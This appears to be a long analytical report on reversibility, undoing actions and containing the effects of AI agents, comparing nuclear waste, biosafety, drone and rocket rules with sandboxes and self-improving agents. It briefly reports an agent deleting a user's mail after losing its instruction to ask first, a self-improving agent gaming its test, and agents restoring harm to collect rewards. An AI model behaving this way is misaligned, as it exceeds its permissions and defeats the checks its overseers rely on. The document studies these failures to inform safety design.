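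Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back. Even the sideways push is not strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after returning it. Agents trained with the cruder penalty pushed the box into the corner, and those trained with relative reachability took the longer route.

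However, the measure doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first gives $d=0.5$, and breaking all of them gives almost exactly 1. The measure also gives every state equal weight. In a model this simple, any single permanent change halves the number of reachable states, whether it is a scratch on a table or a death. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others. They also point out that nobody can compute the exact measure for environments much more complex than grid worlds, since it compares every pair of states.

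Their work on the baseline $s'$ is more useful for defining what it means to undo an action. In one test, the baseline was the obvious choice, the state in which the agent started. Agents trained with relative reachability took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached a hungry customer, because eating it would change the world irreversibly. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted removed this incentive but could create another. In a second test, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. Under some versions of the penalty, they collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since it would have broken without them. Comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that step avoided both problems.

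People who try to undo an action can either restore the world as it was before the action or try to bring about the world as it would be now if the action had never happened.

### Restoring and compensating

People cannot exactly undo many actions, but they can remedy the harm. For example, an agent that books the wrong train can cancel the ticket for a fee. Such an action is compensable if the affected party accepts the remaining loss.

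Whether a remedy is acceptable depends on who is judging it. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if a remedy leaves the world acceptable under the user's new instructions. One of their examples is an email followed by a correction, which may satisfy the user but not a recipient who acted on the first email. They also show that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no algorithm can avoid the burden of the remedy. This follows directly from their definitions, but it means that better planning after the fact does not help, so developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

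In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi divide actions into five classes. They also drafted a registry of labels for 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Several examples below involve Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files.

| Class | Test | Example | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
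| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Viewing changes that are ready to save in Git | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent's side can put back the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Saving a new version in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes that are ready to save in Git | 39 |
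| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Changing records in a database | 115 |

An action with several effects belongs to the highest class that applies to any of them, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords and physical conditions.

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party using the tool must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Finally, the changed state must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outsider. A log of every change might satisfy only the first condition.

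### When recovery destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether particular undo procedures work. In the file experiment, they saved a copy of a text file, then edited the file in the role of the agent. In some runs, they then made a second edit in the role of a colleague. They tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

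| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Original text returns | Colleague's work is lost | Colleague's work is lost |
| Restore the copy only if nobody has edited the file since | Original text returns | Method stops and leaves the file alone | Method stops and leaves the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy to isolate the agent's edit | Original text returns | Agent's edit disappears, colleague's work stays | Method stops and leaves the file alone |

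Restoring the saved copy always reproduced the original text exactly, so it met the strict definition of undoing even when it destroyed a colleague's work. Restoring removes every change made since the copy was saved, including changes made by other people. The merge is meant to produce the file as it would have been without the agent. When the agent's edits overlap with someone else's, software cannot determine what that file would contain, so a person has to decide.

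Their experiments with Git and SQLite, a small database program, showed the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row, deleting the table restored the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. In Git, the command for going back one version removed a colleague's later version from the top of the history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. In both programs, a check for later changes stopped the undo and preserved the other person's work. Any workable definition of undoing therefore has to protect legitimate changes that other people have made in the meantime.

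In other cases, whether an undo worked depended on the circumstances. The standard undo for saving a version in Git usually worked, but if the user was in the middle of merging two lines of work, it restored the files and lost the markers that recorded the unfinished merge. Changing database records is labeled R4 in the registry because SQLite makes the change permanent before the tool finishes, so a later rollback command has nothing to undo. Waghmare and Sufi could still restore the old values if they had saved them beforehand and nobody had changed the same record since. When they closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

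These were small tests on invented files and records, and Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to probe specific claims. Nobody outside the experiment saw the changes, and no two people wrote at the same time. The results do not measure how often recovery fails in practice, but they do show that a tool's name is not enough to determine whether its effects are reversible.

### Disagreement over the labels

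Waghmare and Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools from their registry. Sufi rated 148 and withheld judgment on two for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher (less recoverable) and six were lower.

Much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about who might see a change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for the chance that something goes wrong. When a change incidentally triggers a notification, the registry classifies it by whether someone can undo the change itself, but a reviewer who counts everyone who might see it will choose a higher class. Needing another person's help with the recovery moves an action out of R1. The definition of reversibility doesn't settle these questions, so two people can agree on every fact about a tool and still disagree about the class.

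Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so the match rate of 51 percent does not measure accuracy. AI systems helped draft the registry and proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Some proposals contained errors. One rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can optionally write results to a file. The sample also overrepresents the difficult middle classes because it includes every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74 percent.

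Agreement varied widely by class. The ratings matched for 28 of the 34 tools labeled R0 (the action changes nothing) and 30 of the 34 labeled R4 (nobody can undo it), but for only one of the 31 labeled R1 (someone can fully restore what it changed). Sufi moved the other 30 to a higher class. A policy of tolerating unpredictable behavior because people can reverse it therefore relies on the label with the least agreement.

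### Reversal over time

Undoing something usually gets harder with time, as it does for the shopping agent once the parcel has shipped. Nuclear waste specialists have a scale for this. Most countries with nuclear waste plan to bury it hundreds of meters underground, but many people want to be able to change their minds. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), which sets out the six-stage scale, uses "reversibility" for the ability to go back on a decision and "retrievability" for the ability to recover buried waste.

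| Stage | Where the waste is | What it takes to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage | Removal as planned in the design |
| 2 | In an underground disposal cell | Running the placement operation backward |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Preparatory work underground |
| 4 | In a sealed zone | Digging out the access galleries again |
| 5 | In a closed repository | New shafts or tunnels from the surface, and purpose-built facilities |
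| 6 | In packages that have decayed, in the distant future | Mining |

Retrieval does not become strictly impossible anywhere on the scale, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls it a matter of degree. Its later brochure, *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), even describes burial as "in principle always a reversible technology". This is the opposite extreme from Planck. Almost everything is reversible if any amount of effort is allowed, so a definition needs to state how much effort is allowed. The agency aims only to keep the effort reasonable if a later society decides that it wants the waste back.

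Making waste easier to retrieve can also reduce safety. Backfilling and sealing the repository allows the rock and barriers to protect the public without human upkeep, but it also makes the waste harder to reach. Keeping tunnels open makes retrieval easier but requires guards and maintenance. Retrieval itself would expose workers to radiation and require a new license. Any account of what it takes to undo an action should therefore include the harm that undoing it can cause.

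The agency holds that regulators should license a closed repository only if evidence shows it would be safe without any retrieval. For sections that are still open, however, the safety case may rely on workers being able to take a package out again. This supports a limited version of the proposal for open-ended AI systems, in which the safety argument can rely partly on reversal while people are present, know what they are looking for and have the equipment ready.

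Bergen, in *Reversible Experiments*, argues that the agency's approach does not fit its own reasons for wanting reversibility. The agency wants it partly because future technology might make the waste useful or harmless, and because a repository might perform worse than expected. Both reasons become more likely to matter as time passes, while retrieval becomes harder. Bergen calls a technology reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can undo its undesirable results. He thinks burial meets neither condition, at least in the United States, where institutions became so committed to it that switching is difficult even though no civilian repository has ever opened.

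Definitions that deal with single actions omit the first condition, which AI systems also need. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's record every night, a technician who restores it every morning has reversed each deletion without solving the problem.

On the second condition, Bergen ranks four ways of undoing results by how close they come to an ideal reversal. The best is to remove the source of the problem and let the surroundings recover by themselves. The second is to remove the source and rebuild what was there. The third is to contain the source without removing it, which is mainly what burial does, and the last is to compensate the victims. Because the ranking reflects closeness to the original state, it is a poor guide to which remedy a victim would prefer. Someone with a dented car may well choose a generous payment over a slow repair.

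### Hard cases

Suppose an agent posts a private document on a public website and deletes it a minute later. Deleting it restores the website, but anyone who read the document still knows what it said. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4 for this reason. Some leaks may still be repairable. If the document contained a password and nobody has used it yet, changing the password makes whatever it protected secure again, whereas a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis. Treating both leaks as irreversible is overcautious for some passwords, but the owner can rarely be sure that nobody used the password before it was changed.

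If an agent pays the wrong company $900 and the company returns the money three weeks later, the bank balance is the same as if the mistake had never happened. If the account holder had plenty of savings, the action was reversible with some paperwork. But if the missing money made the account holder late with the rent, the refund doesn't remove the late fee or the landlord's distrust. The payment is then compensable at best, and only if someone covers those losses too. The same transaction can fall into different classes for different people, and a label on the payment tool cannot show this.

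Suppose an AI agent that handles insurance claims wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's medicine, and a clerk overturns the decision a month later. The clerk has restored one database field to its proper value, but the patient has gone a month without medicine, and some illnesses do lasting damage in that time. Anyone who assesses only the record will call the action reversible, so the assessment has to include the patient's condition.

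Measures that compare an action with doing nothing can also miss the harm of a refusal. If the patient gets no medicine until the agent approves the claim, refusing and doing nothing lead to the same result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in their own baseline. If an agent driving a car would crash by doing nothing, it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. For an insurance claim, a fair baseline is what the insurer owed the patient.

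When Waghmare and Sufi created one kind of SQLite table and then deleted it, SQLite left behind a permanent, empty internal table that it uses for numbering rows. Because of this leftover table, the action was not undone by the strict definition, and they place it in R2. Most users would call it reversible under a definition limited to what matters. The label makes little difference because the harm is close to zero either way.

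**Temporary severe pain.** Suppose an agent controlling a hospital pump wrongly stops a patient's painkiller for an hour. A nurse restarts the pump and the patient recovers completely, but nothing can undo the hour of agony. Comparing the patient's condition before and after would show no difference. Relative reachability, in the version that ignores delay, also stays at zero throughout, because the nurse can restart the pump at any moment.

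Whether the hour of agony can be undone depends on how much of the past counts as part of the state. If all of it counts, a world in which the patient has suffered differs from one in which the patient has not, but every action is then irreversible, like the July in Sunstein's example. If none of it counts, the hour of agony is reversible. If only the past events that matter count, someone has to decide which ones are bad enough to include, and that is already a judgment of severity.

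### Severity as a separate judgment

The residual harm of an action $x$ can be divided into three parts:

$$r(x)=\int_0^{T} h_x(t)\,dt + c_x + \ell_x .$$

Here $T$ is the time until people complete the repair, $h_x(t)$ is the rate at which the action does harm in the meantime, $c_x$ is the cost of the repair, and $\ell_x$ is the permanent loss. Calling an action reversible within a stated time and at a stated cost limits $T$ and $c_x$ and implies that $\ell_x$ is zero, but it doesn't limit $h_x$. Misfiling a document and stopping a painkiller may both take an hour to reverse at the same small cost, but they differ almost entirely in how much harm they do during that hour.

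It is also a mistake to treat every irreversible action as grave. The leftover SQLite table causes a permanent loss $\ell_x$ above zero, but the loss is so small that nobody would give up a useful action to avoid it. The five classes rank actions only by how well people can recover from them, so a harmless R4 action can be preferable to a cruel R1 action.

Quick repair reduces severity when harm builds up gradually, because it shortens $T$, but it does little when most of the harm comes at once. A false message telling parents that their child has died causes terrible distress even if a correction follows within a minute. To keep the worst case below a threshold, an assessor needs to estimate how much harm an action can do before anyone could step in, because the action's reversibility class does not provide this estimate.

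## What it means to contain the effects of an action

Containing an action's effects means limiting where, to whom and how far they can spread, whatever the system does. These limits matter when harm happens at once and repair comes too late, as with the distress caused by a false report of a child's death. If the agent sending the report can write to only ten addresses, at most ten households will receive it.

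Containment has to limit an action's effects whatever the system does, so it cannot depend on the system behaving well. An instruction to email only colleagues is not containment, because it works only while the agent follows it. The OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's mail, for example, had lost its instruction to ask first. A mail server that rejects every outside address would work even if the agent lost its instruction.

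The worst-case condition has a counterpart for spread. Let $s_k(x,w)$ measure how far the effects of a run $x$ spread in some respect $k$ when the world is in state $w$. Containment in that respect means that

$$\max_{x\in X,\;w\in W} s_k(x,w)\le b_k ,$$

where $b_k$ is the limit. A system can meet this condition in one respect and fail it in another.

| What the limit covers | Example | What it leaves open |
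|---|---|---|
| Place | An agent can change files in one folder only | Other programs may act on those files |
| People exposed | Only 20 volunteers can see the output | Each of them could suffer badly |
| Resources | An agent can use ten hours of computing time | A short program can do great damage |
| Duration | Access to an account ends after an hour | Effects that began within the hour may continue |
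| Copying and self-spread | A microbe cannot reproduce outside the laboratory | The original microbes can still infect someone |

An effect that spreads on its own can make the other limits ineffective. Suppose a message reaches $n$ people, and each recipient passes it on to an average of $m$ new people, who do the same. The expected total is $n(1+m+m^2+\dots)$, which equals $n/(1-m)$ when $m$ is below 1. With 100 first readers, the total is 200 when $m=0.5$ and 1,000 when $m=0.9$. When $m$ is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and only the number of people left to reach limits the spread. A cap on first readers can therefore be relied on to limit exposure only if $m$ is known to be below 1. The same arithmetic applies to a computer worm or an escaped organism.

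An action's effects can be contained but irreversible, or reversible but uncontained. Engineers who run an engine until it explodes on a remote test stand lose the engine for good, but the fragments stay inside the fence. The owner can accept this loss in advance because its size is known. A false rumor that a bank is failing may reach a million people, and the bank may still win back all its depositors by publishing its accounts. That recovery depends on the correction reaching the people who heard the rumor, so wider spread makes reversal harder.

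### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could cause disease or disrupt ecosystems. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, biologists agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should be part of the design of every experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

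They described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats, a ban on eating and prompt disinfection. The highest required air locks, negative air pressure, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste. They expected physical barriers to contribute less than biological ones, which were bacteria too weak to survive in nature and carriers of DNA, called vectors, that could grow only in particular hosts. Anyone relying on these weakened organisms had to test them rigorously first.

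Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that little was known about how laboratory strains survive outside. They therefore wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning. They also judged that some experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, should wait because no existing barrier was good enough. Their approach is close to the proposal for open-ended AI systems, since it let researchers make organisms whose properties nobody could forecast. But to choose a barrier, researchers still had to forecast how bad an escape would be.

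The US National Institutes of Health developed these principles into guidelines that bind the institutions it funds. NIH (2024) sorts microbes into four risk groups, from those not associated with disease in healthy adults to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. It also defines four biosafety levels for laboratories, and a microbe's risk group is only a starting point for choosing the level. For example, dengue viruses belong to the second risk group and researchers may grow them at the second biosafety level, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with them. NIH (2024) calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

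The guidelines let laboratories trade some barriers against others. A laboratory that needs level 3 equipment with a moderately weakened host may use level 2 equipment if it switches to a more strongly weakened host. To qualify as more strongly weakened, no more than one in $10^8$ host cells may pass on the inserted DNA in tests that imitate the natural environment. Because this limits only the fraction of cells, the number that could pass on the DNA grows with the volume spilled. A dense bacterial culture holds roughly a billion cells per milliliter, so about ten cells could pass on the DNA after a one-milliliter spill, and about 100,000 after a ten-liter spill. The guidelines have separate rules for cultures above ten liters.

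This method is harder to apply to new combinations. When an organism contains sequences from many sources, NIH suggests first considering the highest risk group among those sources and assuming that each sequence works as it did in its original host. It also warns that the combination may be more dangerous than any of its sources, so even the highest of their risk groups may be too low. A gene drive can also spread by itself, because it biases inheritance so that a trait becomes more common over generations. Because the uncertainty is greater, NIH suggests considering stricter containment until data support relaxing it.

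According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a draft released on August 19, 2026 will replace the guidelines once the agency finalizes it. NIH (2026) proposes extending the rules from engineered DNA to natural disease agents, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). Today NIH must approve any lowering of containment. Under the draft, an institution's own biosafety committee could lower it for Risk Group 2, while NIH would still decide first requests for Risk Groups 3 and 4.

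### Drones and the people next door

For drones, the hazard is better understood. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, developed a method called SORA for flights too risky for the simplest rules but that may not need full aircraft certification. Its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) divides the surroundings of a flight into nested zones. The drone normally stays in the flight geography. If it strays into the contingency volume around it, the crew must bring it back. If it leaves that too, it should come down within a strip of ground called the ground risk buffer. Beyond the buffer lies the adjacent area, where a runaway drone might crash.

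The adjacent area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For a drone with a top speed of 30 meters per second, this is $30\times180=5{,}400$ meters, or 5.4 km. The containment the operator must provide depends on the size of the drone, the average number of people living around the flight, and an assurance level from I to VI, which reflects confidence that the flight will stay under control. The requirements below apply to a drone up to 8 meters across and leave aside a separate limit on large outdoor gatherings.

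| Average people per km² in the adjacent area | Assurance level I or II | Assurance level IV | Assurance level VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 500 | Medium | Low | Low |
| Under 5,000 | High | Low | Low |
| Under 50,000 | Not permitted under SORA | Medium | Low |
| No upper limit | Not permitted under SORA | Not permitted under SORA | Low |

An operator can therefore fly a less reliable drone by choosing emptier surroundings or building stronger containment, while an operator with better evidence of control needs less containment. The UK CAA's *Containment requirements* include a way to end the flight when the drone leaves its permitted volume, even at the low level, but they require keeping the drone inside the ground risk buffer only at the medium and high levels.

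The three-minute rule is a convention, since a runaway drone with a full battery could fly longer. JARUS describes the adjacent area as the ground where a crash is reasonably expected, and uses average population density because it treats the direction and duration of a runaway flight as random. A runaway drone could still crash in the most crowded street. Operators could manipulate the calculation by extending the operational volume over land they do not intend to use, which changes the neighborhoods that count as adjacent, and JARUS tells authorities to prevent this.

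SORA also covers only one kind of harm, fatal injuries to outsiders on the ground or in the air. It leaves out privacy, environmental damage, financial loss, damage to critical infrastructure and slow harms such as toxic emissions. By this standard, a drone that stays within its permitted volume is fully contained even if it films through a bedroom window.

### Rockets that may fail

US launch rules allow for rocket failures and limit the danger to the public in two ways. As of August 13, 2026, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online federal code, limited the expected number of public casualties to $1\times10^{-4}$ per launch, or one in 10,000 launches. (This total excludes people in aircraft and workers at neighboring launch sites, who have their own limits.) It also limited the probability of becoming a casualty to $1\times10^{-6}$ for any one member of the public.

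The operator must also protect people outside controlled areas against a rare but terrible accident. *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a Federal Aviation Administration presentation, lists three ways to do so. The operator can use a safety system that ends the flight when the rocket strays, show that the rocket is reliable enough, or show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than $1\times10^{-3}$ expected casualties.

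In the simplest case, a rocket can fail in only one way, with probability $p$, and a normal flight endangers nobody. If a failure causes $C$ casualties on average, the expected number of casualties per launch is $E=pC$. The two numerical limits are then $pC\le10^{-4}$ and $C\le10^{-3}$.

| Probability of failure $p$ | Casualties given failure $C$ | Casualties per launch $E$ | Limit on $E$ | Limit on $C$ |
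|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $10^{-5}$ | Met | Exceeded |
| 1 in 10 | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | Met | Met |
| 1 in 2 | $10^{-3}$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | Exceeded | Met |
| Certain | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | Met | Met |

The very reliable rocket in the first row passes the test of average risk but would need a flight-ending system or an accepted case for its reliability. The rocket in the last row always fails but still meets both limits. When $C$ is at or below $10^{-4}$, nobody needs to know $p$. The proposal for unpredictable AI systems is meant to achieve the same thing.

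However, $C$ is an average. A value of $10^{-3}$ is compatible with one chance in a million of 1,000 casualties, so the limit does not cap the worst outcome. It also covers only failures that someone could reasonably foresee. The rules for physical containment come closer to a bound. An operator who relies on physical containment must clear an area of people and show that the rocket lacks the energy to endanger anyone outside it, and no software error can give the rocket more energy than it carries. An orbital rocket carries far too much energy for this, so its operator may have to depend on a system that can end the flight. eCFR requires such operators to account for lost tracking data, the delay before the system acts, and the possibility that it fails.

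### Starship over the Turks and Caicos

On January 16, 2025, SpaceX lost the upper stage of its Starship rocket during the seventh test flight, and burning debris fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands. DW reported Elon Musk's preliminary explanation that leaking fuel had built up pressure above the engine firewall. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a SpaceX spokesman calling Starship "an experimental vehicle". Failure was a known possibility, and authorities had marked out hazard areas beforehand.

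Wccftech's *FAA Confirms SpaceX Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation* reports that the FAA confirmed some debris fell outside the hazard area for aircraft. The agency set up an emergency no-fly zone, called a debris response area. According to Space Explored, it does this only when debris falls outside the planned zones. The FAA told CBS News that it had no reports of injuries to the public. Two weeks later, it confirmed that debris had damaged a car, heise online's *Exploded Starship* reports.

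The outcome doesn't show whether the launch met the limit on expected casualties. The limit allows debris to leave a hazard area if the chance of hurting someone is low enough, and a launch that broke the limit could still injure nobody. If the true value of $C$ were 0.1, a hundred times the $10^{-3}$ in the rules, about nine in ten such failures would cause no injuries. The casualty limits also didn't cover damaged cars or delayed flights.

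The emergency zone protected aircraft only if pilots could leave it in time. ProPublica analyzed flight-tracking data and found several planes inside the projected debris zones when this Starship exploded, and again when another did in March. Keeping planes out also created a danger, because several began to run low on fuel after the January explosion, and at least one declared an emergency and crossed the no-fly zone to reach an airport. For the next launch, in May, the FAA closed more airspace in advance.

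In January 2026 the FAA warned pilots that debris had fallen "within or near" response areas in past accidents, and that it might fall over oceans without radar coverage, where the agency does not set up response areas. When ProPublica reported the warning, neither SpaceX nor the FAA had released data showing where the Starship debris fell. Without those data, outsiders cannot check how well the response areas matched where the debris landed.

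### Where a limit gets its credibility

The most dependable limits on rockets and drones come from physics. A machine's speed and energy limit how far it can travel, even if engineers don't know why it malfunctioned. Biologists were less certain, but they could test whether a weakened strain survived outside its special conditions.

Barriers that fail for different reasons also help. A torn air filter does not make a weakened bacterium any hardier, so both protections would have to fail separately for an accident to cause harm. Regulators can also measure and reduce exposure, for example by counting the people who live near a drone flight or closing a beach before a launch. In the Starship case, safety depended heavily on such measurements because planes move and an explosion can happen at many points along the route, which made the physical limit too wide to be useful.

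Software can have some of the same advantages. A computer with no connection to others restricts a program much as a fence restricts a vehicle. The sandboxes that developers use for testing are based on this idea. But once a program can reach the internet, distance no longer limits its effects. It can send copies of a file to every continent in the three minutes a drone needs to fly 5.4 km.

Because layers of software on one computer can share a flaw, an independent barrier usually has to be outside that computer. A spending cap enforced by a bank, for example, holds even if an agent takes over its owner's computer. An agent's exposure is harder to measure than a drone's. An engineer can list the accounts the agent can open today, but one of them may contain passwords to others. In biosafety, NIH does not extend its approval of a weakened host and vector to altered versions, and it requires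 complete new test data after substantial changes. By the same standard, tests of an agent's limits would no longer be valid once it acquired new tools.

Information is much harder to contain because it is easy to copy and the copies are as good as the original. The nearest equivalent of a weakened bacterium is information that is useless elsewhere, such as a password that expires in an hour or an encrypted file whose key never leaves the company. Thieves gain little by copying these. Readable instructions for making a dangerous virus have no such protection, so containing them requires restricting who can read them.

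Limiting an agent's first audience may not contain the effects of persuasion. A developer can show the agent's arguments to only 20 people and then switch it off, but those readers keep their new beliefs and may repeat them. People's skepticism is a poor substitute for independent barriers, because friends often trust the same sources and change their minds together. The value of $m$ also depends on what the agent writes. If an open-ended system generates many messages and keeps those that people share most, it is selecting for a high $m$, so past measurements of how far messages spread become a poor guide to how far the next one will spread.

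Developers can still choose readers who have no power to act on what they read, and keep the messages away from officials, investors and people with large followings. This makes serious harm less likely, but estimating how far the effects could spread then depends on predicting what the readers will do.

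## Simulations, sandboxes and laboratories as places for open-ended search

A developer who cannot predict what a search will produce can still decide where to run it. In a simulation, the system's actions have no physical effects. In a sandbox, the system writes and runs real programs, but on a computer that limits their running time and their access to files and networks. In a laboratory, robots mix real chemicals or handle biological material in a building meant to contain the effects.

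| Setting | What is real | What it holds back | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the calculation | All physical effects | Designs and programs that people copy out |
| Sandbox | Running programs and changed files | Access to other computers, accounts and data | Results, and anything sent through a connection left open |
| Laboratory | Reactions, heat and moving machinery | The spread of materials beyond the building | Results, samples and products (staff inside can also get hurt) |

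The settings also differ in how much harm trying a bad idea can do. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for the problem of finding good designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. As a simple exercise, they suggest searching for many new ways of moving without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Crashes hardly matter in a simulation, where a robot can hit the wall a million times and use up only electricity. A laboratory has to make a candidate to evaluate it, so someone must reject the dangerous experiments before the laboratory's robots run them, which requires some ability to predict their results.

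### Programs that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandboxed system that improves its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the newer system tests each change instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program through which a language model reads, writes and runs code. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The language model stays the same throughout.

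After 80 rounds with a 2024 language model, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, up from 20 percent. The system's inventions included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best one. Twice, an agent scored below its parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded the lower-scoring agents that led to these gains.

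In the original system, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite that procedure too. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen during the search.

| Version | Predicting which papers a conference accepted | Designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
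| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0 | 0.12 |

The starting score on papers was zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of that gain came from learning to use the right one. The improvement procedures also worked on a new subject, grading mathematics solutions. Over 50 rounds, they raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the original procedure typically made no gain.

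Both teams used isolated containers with time limits to run all the code their agents wrote, and they kept records of every change. The Hyperagents containers also had limits on memory and computing power and no general access to outside networks. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or scored offspring. Because the archive keeps old versions, researchers can go back to any earlier agent and trace where a change came from. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behavior in the 2025 agents and did not deploy them in real software development.

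A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right thing. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine in a side experiment to reduce hallucinations (false statements by a language model), and found that one variant had gamed its test. Restoring an old version can also bring back its flaws. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, developers need to retest archived agents whenever they tighten the safety rules.

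*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that has more of its limits in a part of the software it cannot edit. Network access is off by default. The software rejects any change that touches the grading system and holds changes for review if they bring suspiciously large gains. People can roll back any generation, and the agents cannot publish anything.

### An autonomous laboratory

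In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of inside living ones. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots combined the ingredients in 20-microliter drops on 384-well plates. The target protein was fluorescent, so instruments could measure the yield from its glow. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

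The laboratory ran six rounds in six months. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent below the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27 percent higher. This search had a fixed goal, so it was less open-ended than POET, but nobody specified in advance which combinations it would find.

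Before each run, software checked the plate layout, the control samples and the volume of each ingredient. These checks ensured that the robots could carry out the experiment, but not that it was safe. The list of available ingredients was a firmer limit. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additions, and staff bought the ones that suppliers sold. New ingredients therefore had to go through people, although the stated test was whether they were for sale. Staff also prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

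Other laboratories check for physical hazards. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, which tests each experiment on a virtual copy of the workbench and rejects robot movements that would cause a collision and combinations of chemicals that could react dangerously. Someone can still be hurt when the instructions are correct. In an example from *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a machine seals plates with heat, and a person or another device may take a plate before it has cooled. The software therefore has to check the actual state of the equipment as well as the plan. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that conventional laboratory rules leave much of this checking to the judgment of someone in the room.

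None of these checks covers what the finished product could do. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, makes this point about AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. Such a laboratory could run without accidents and still help someone make a dangerous organism. Turner adds that the AutoDNA study doesn't show that novices could do this, and that the laboratory's staff still prepared materials and dealt with some equipment failures. Biosafety levels don't address this risk either, since they are meant to prevent accidental escapes, not deliberate misuse of a product.

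### The gap between simulation and reality

A design that works in a simulation may fail in the physical world, because every simulator leaves things out. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from such failures.

The robot task in *Hyperagents* shows how the omissions could matter. During the search, agents wrote rewards that taught a simulated robot to walk forward. For the final test, they had to write a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The rewards they wrote almost always made the robot jump, which scores higher than the more obvious solution of standing tall. With a real robot, repeated hard landings might break one of its legs or injure someone nearby. Testing in the simulation won't reveal the danger to people unless it includes a person who could get hurt.

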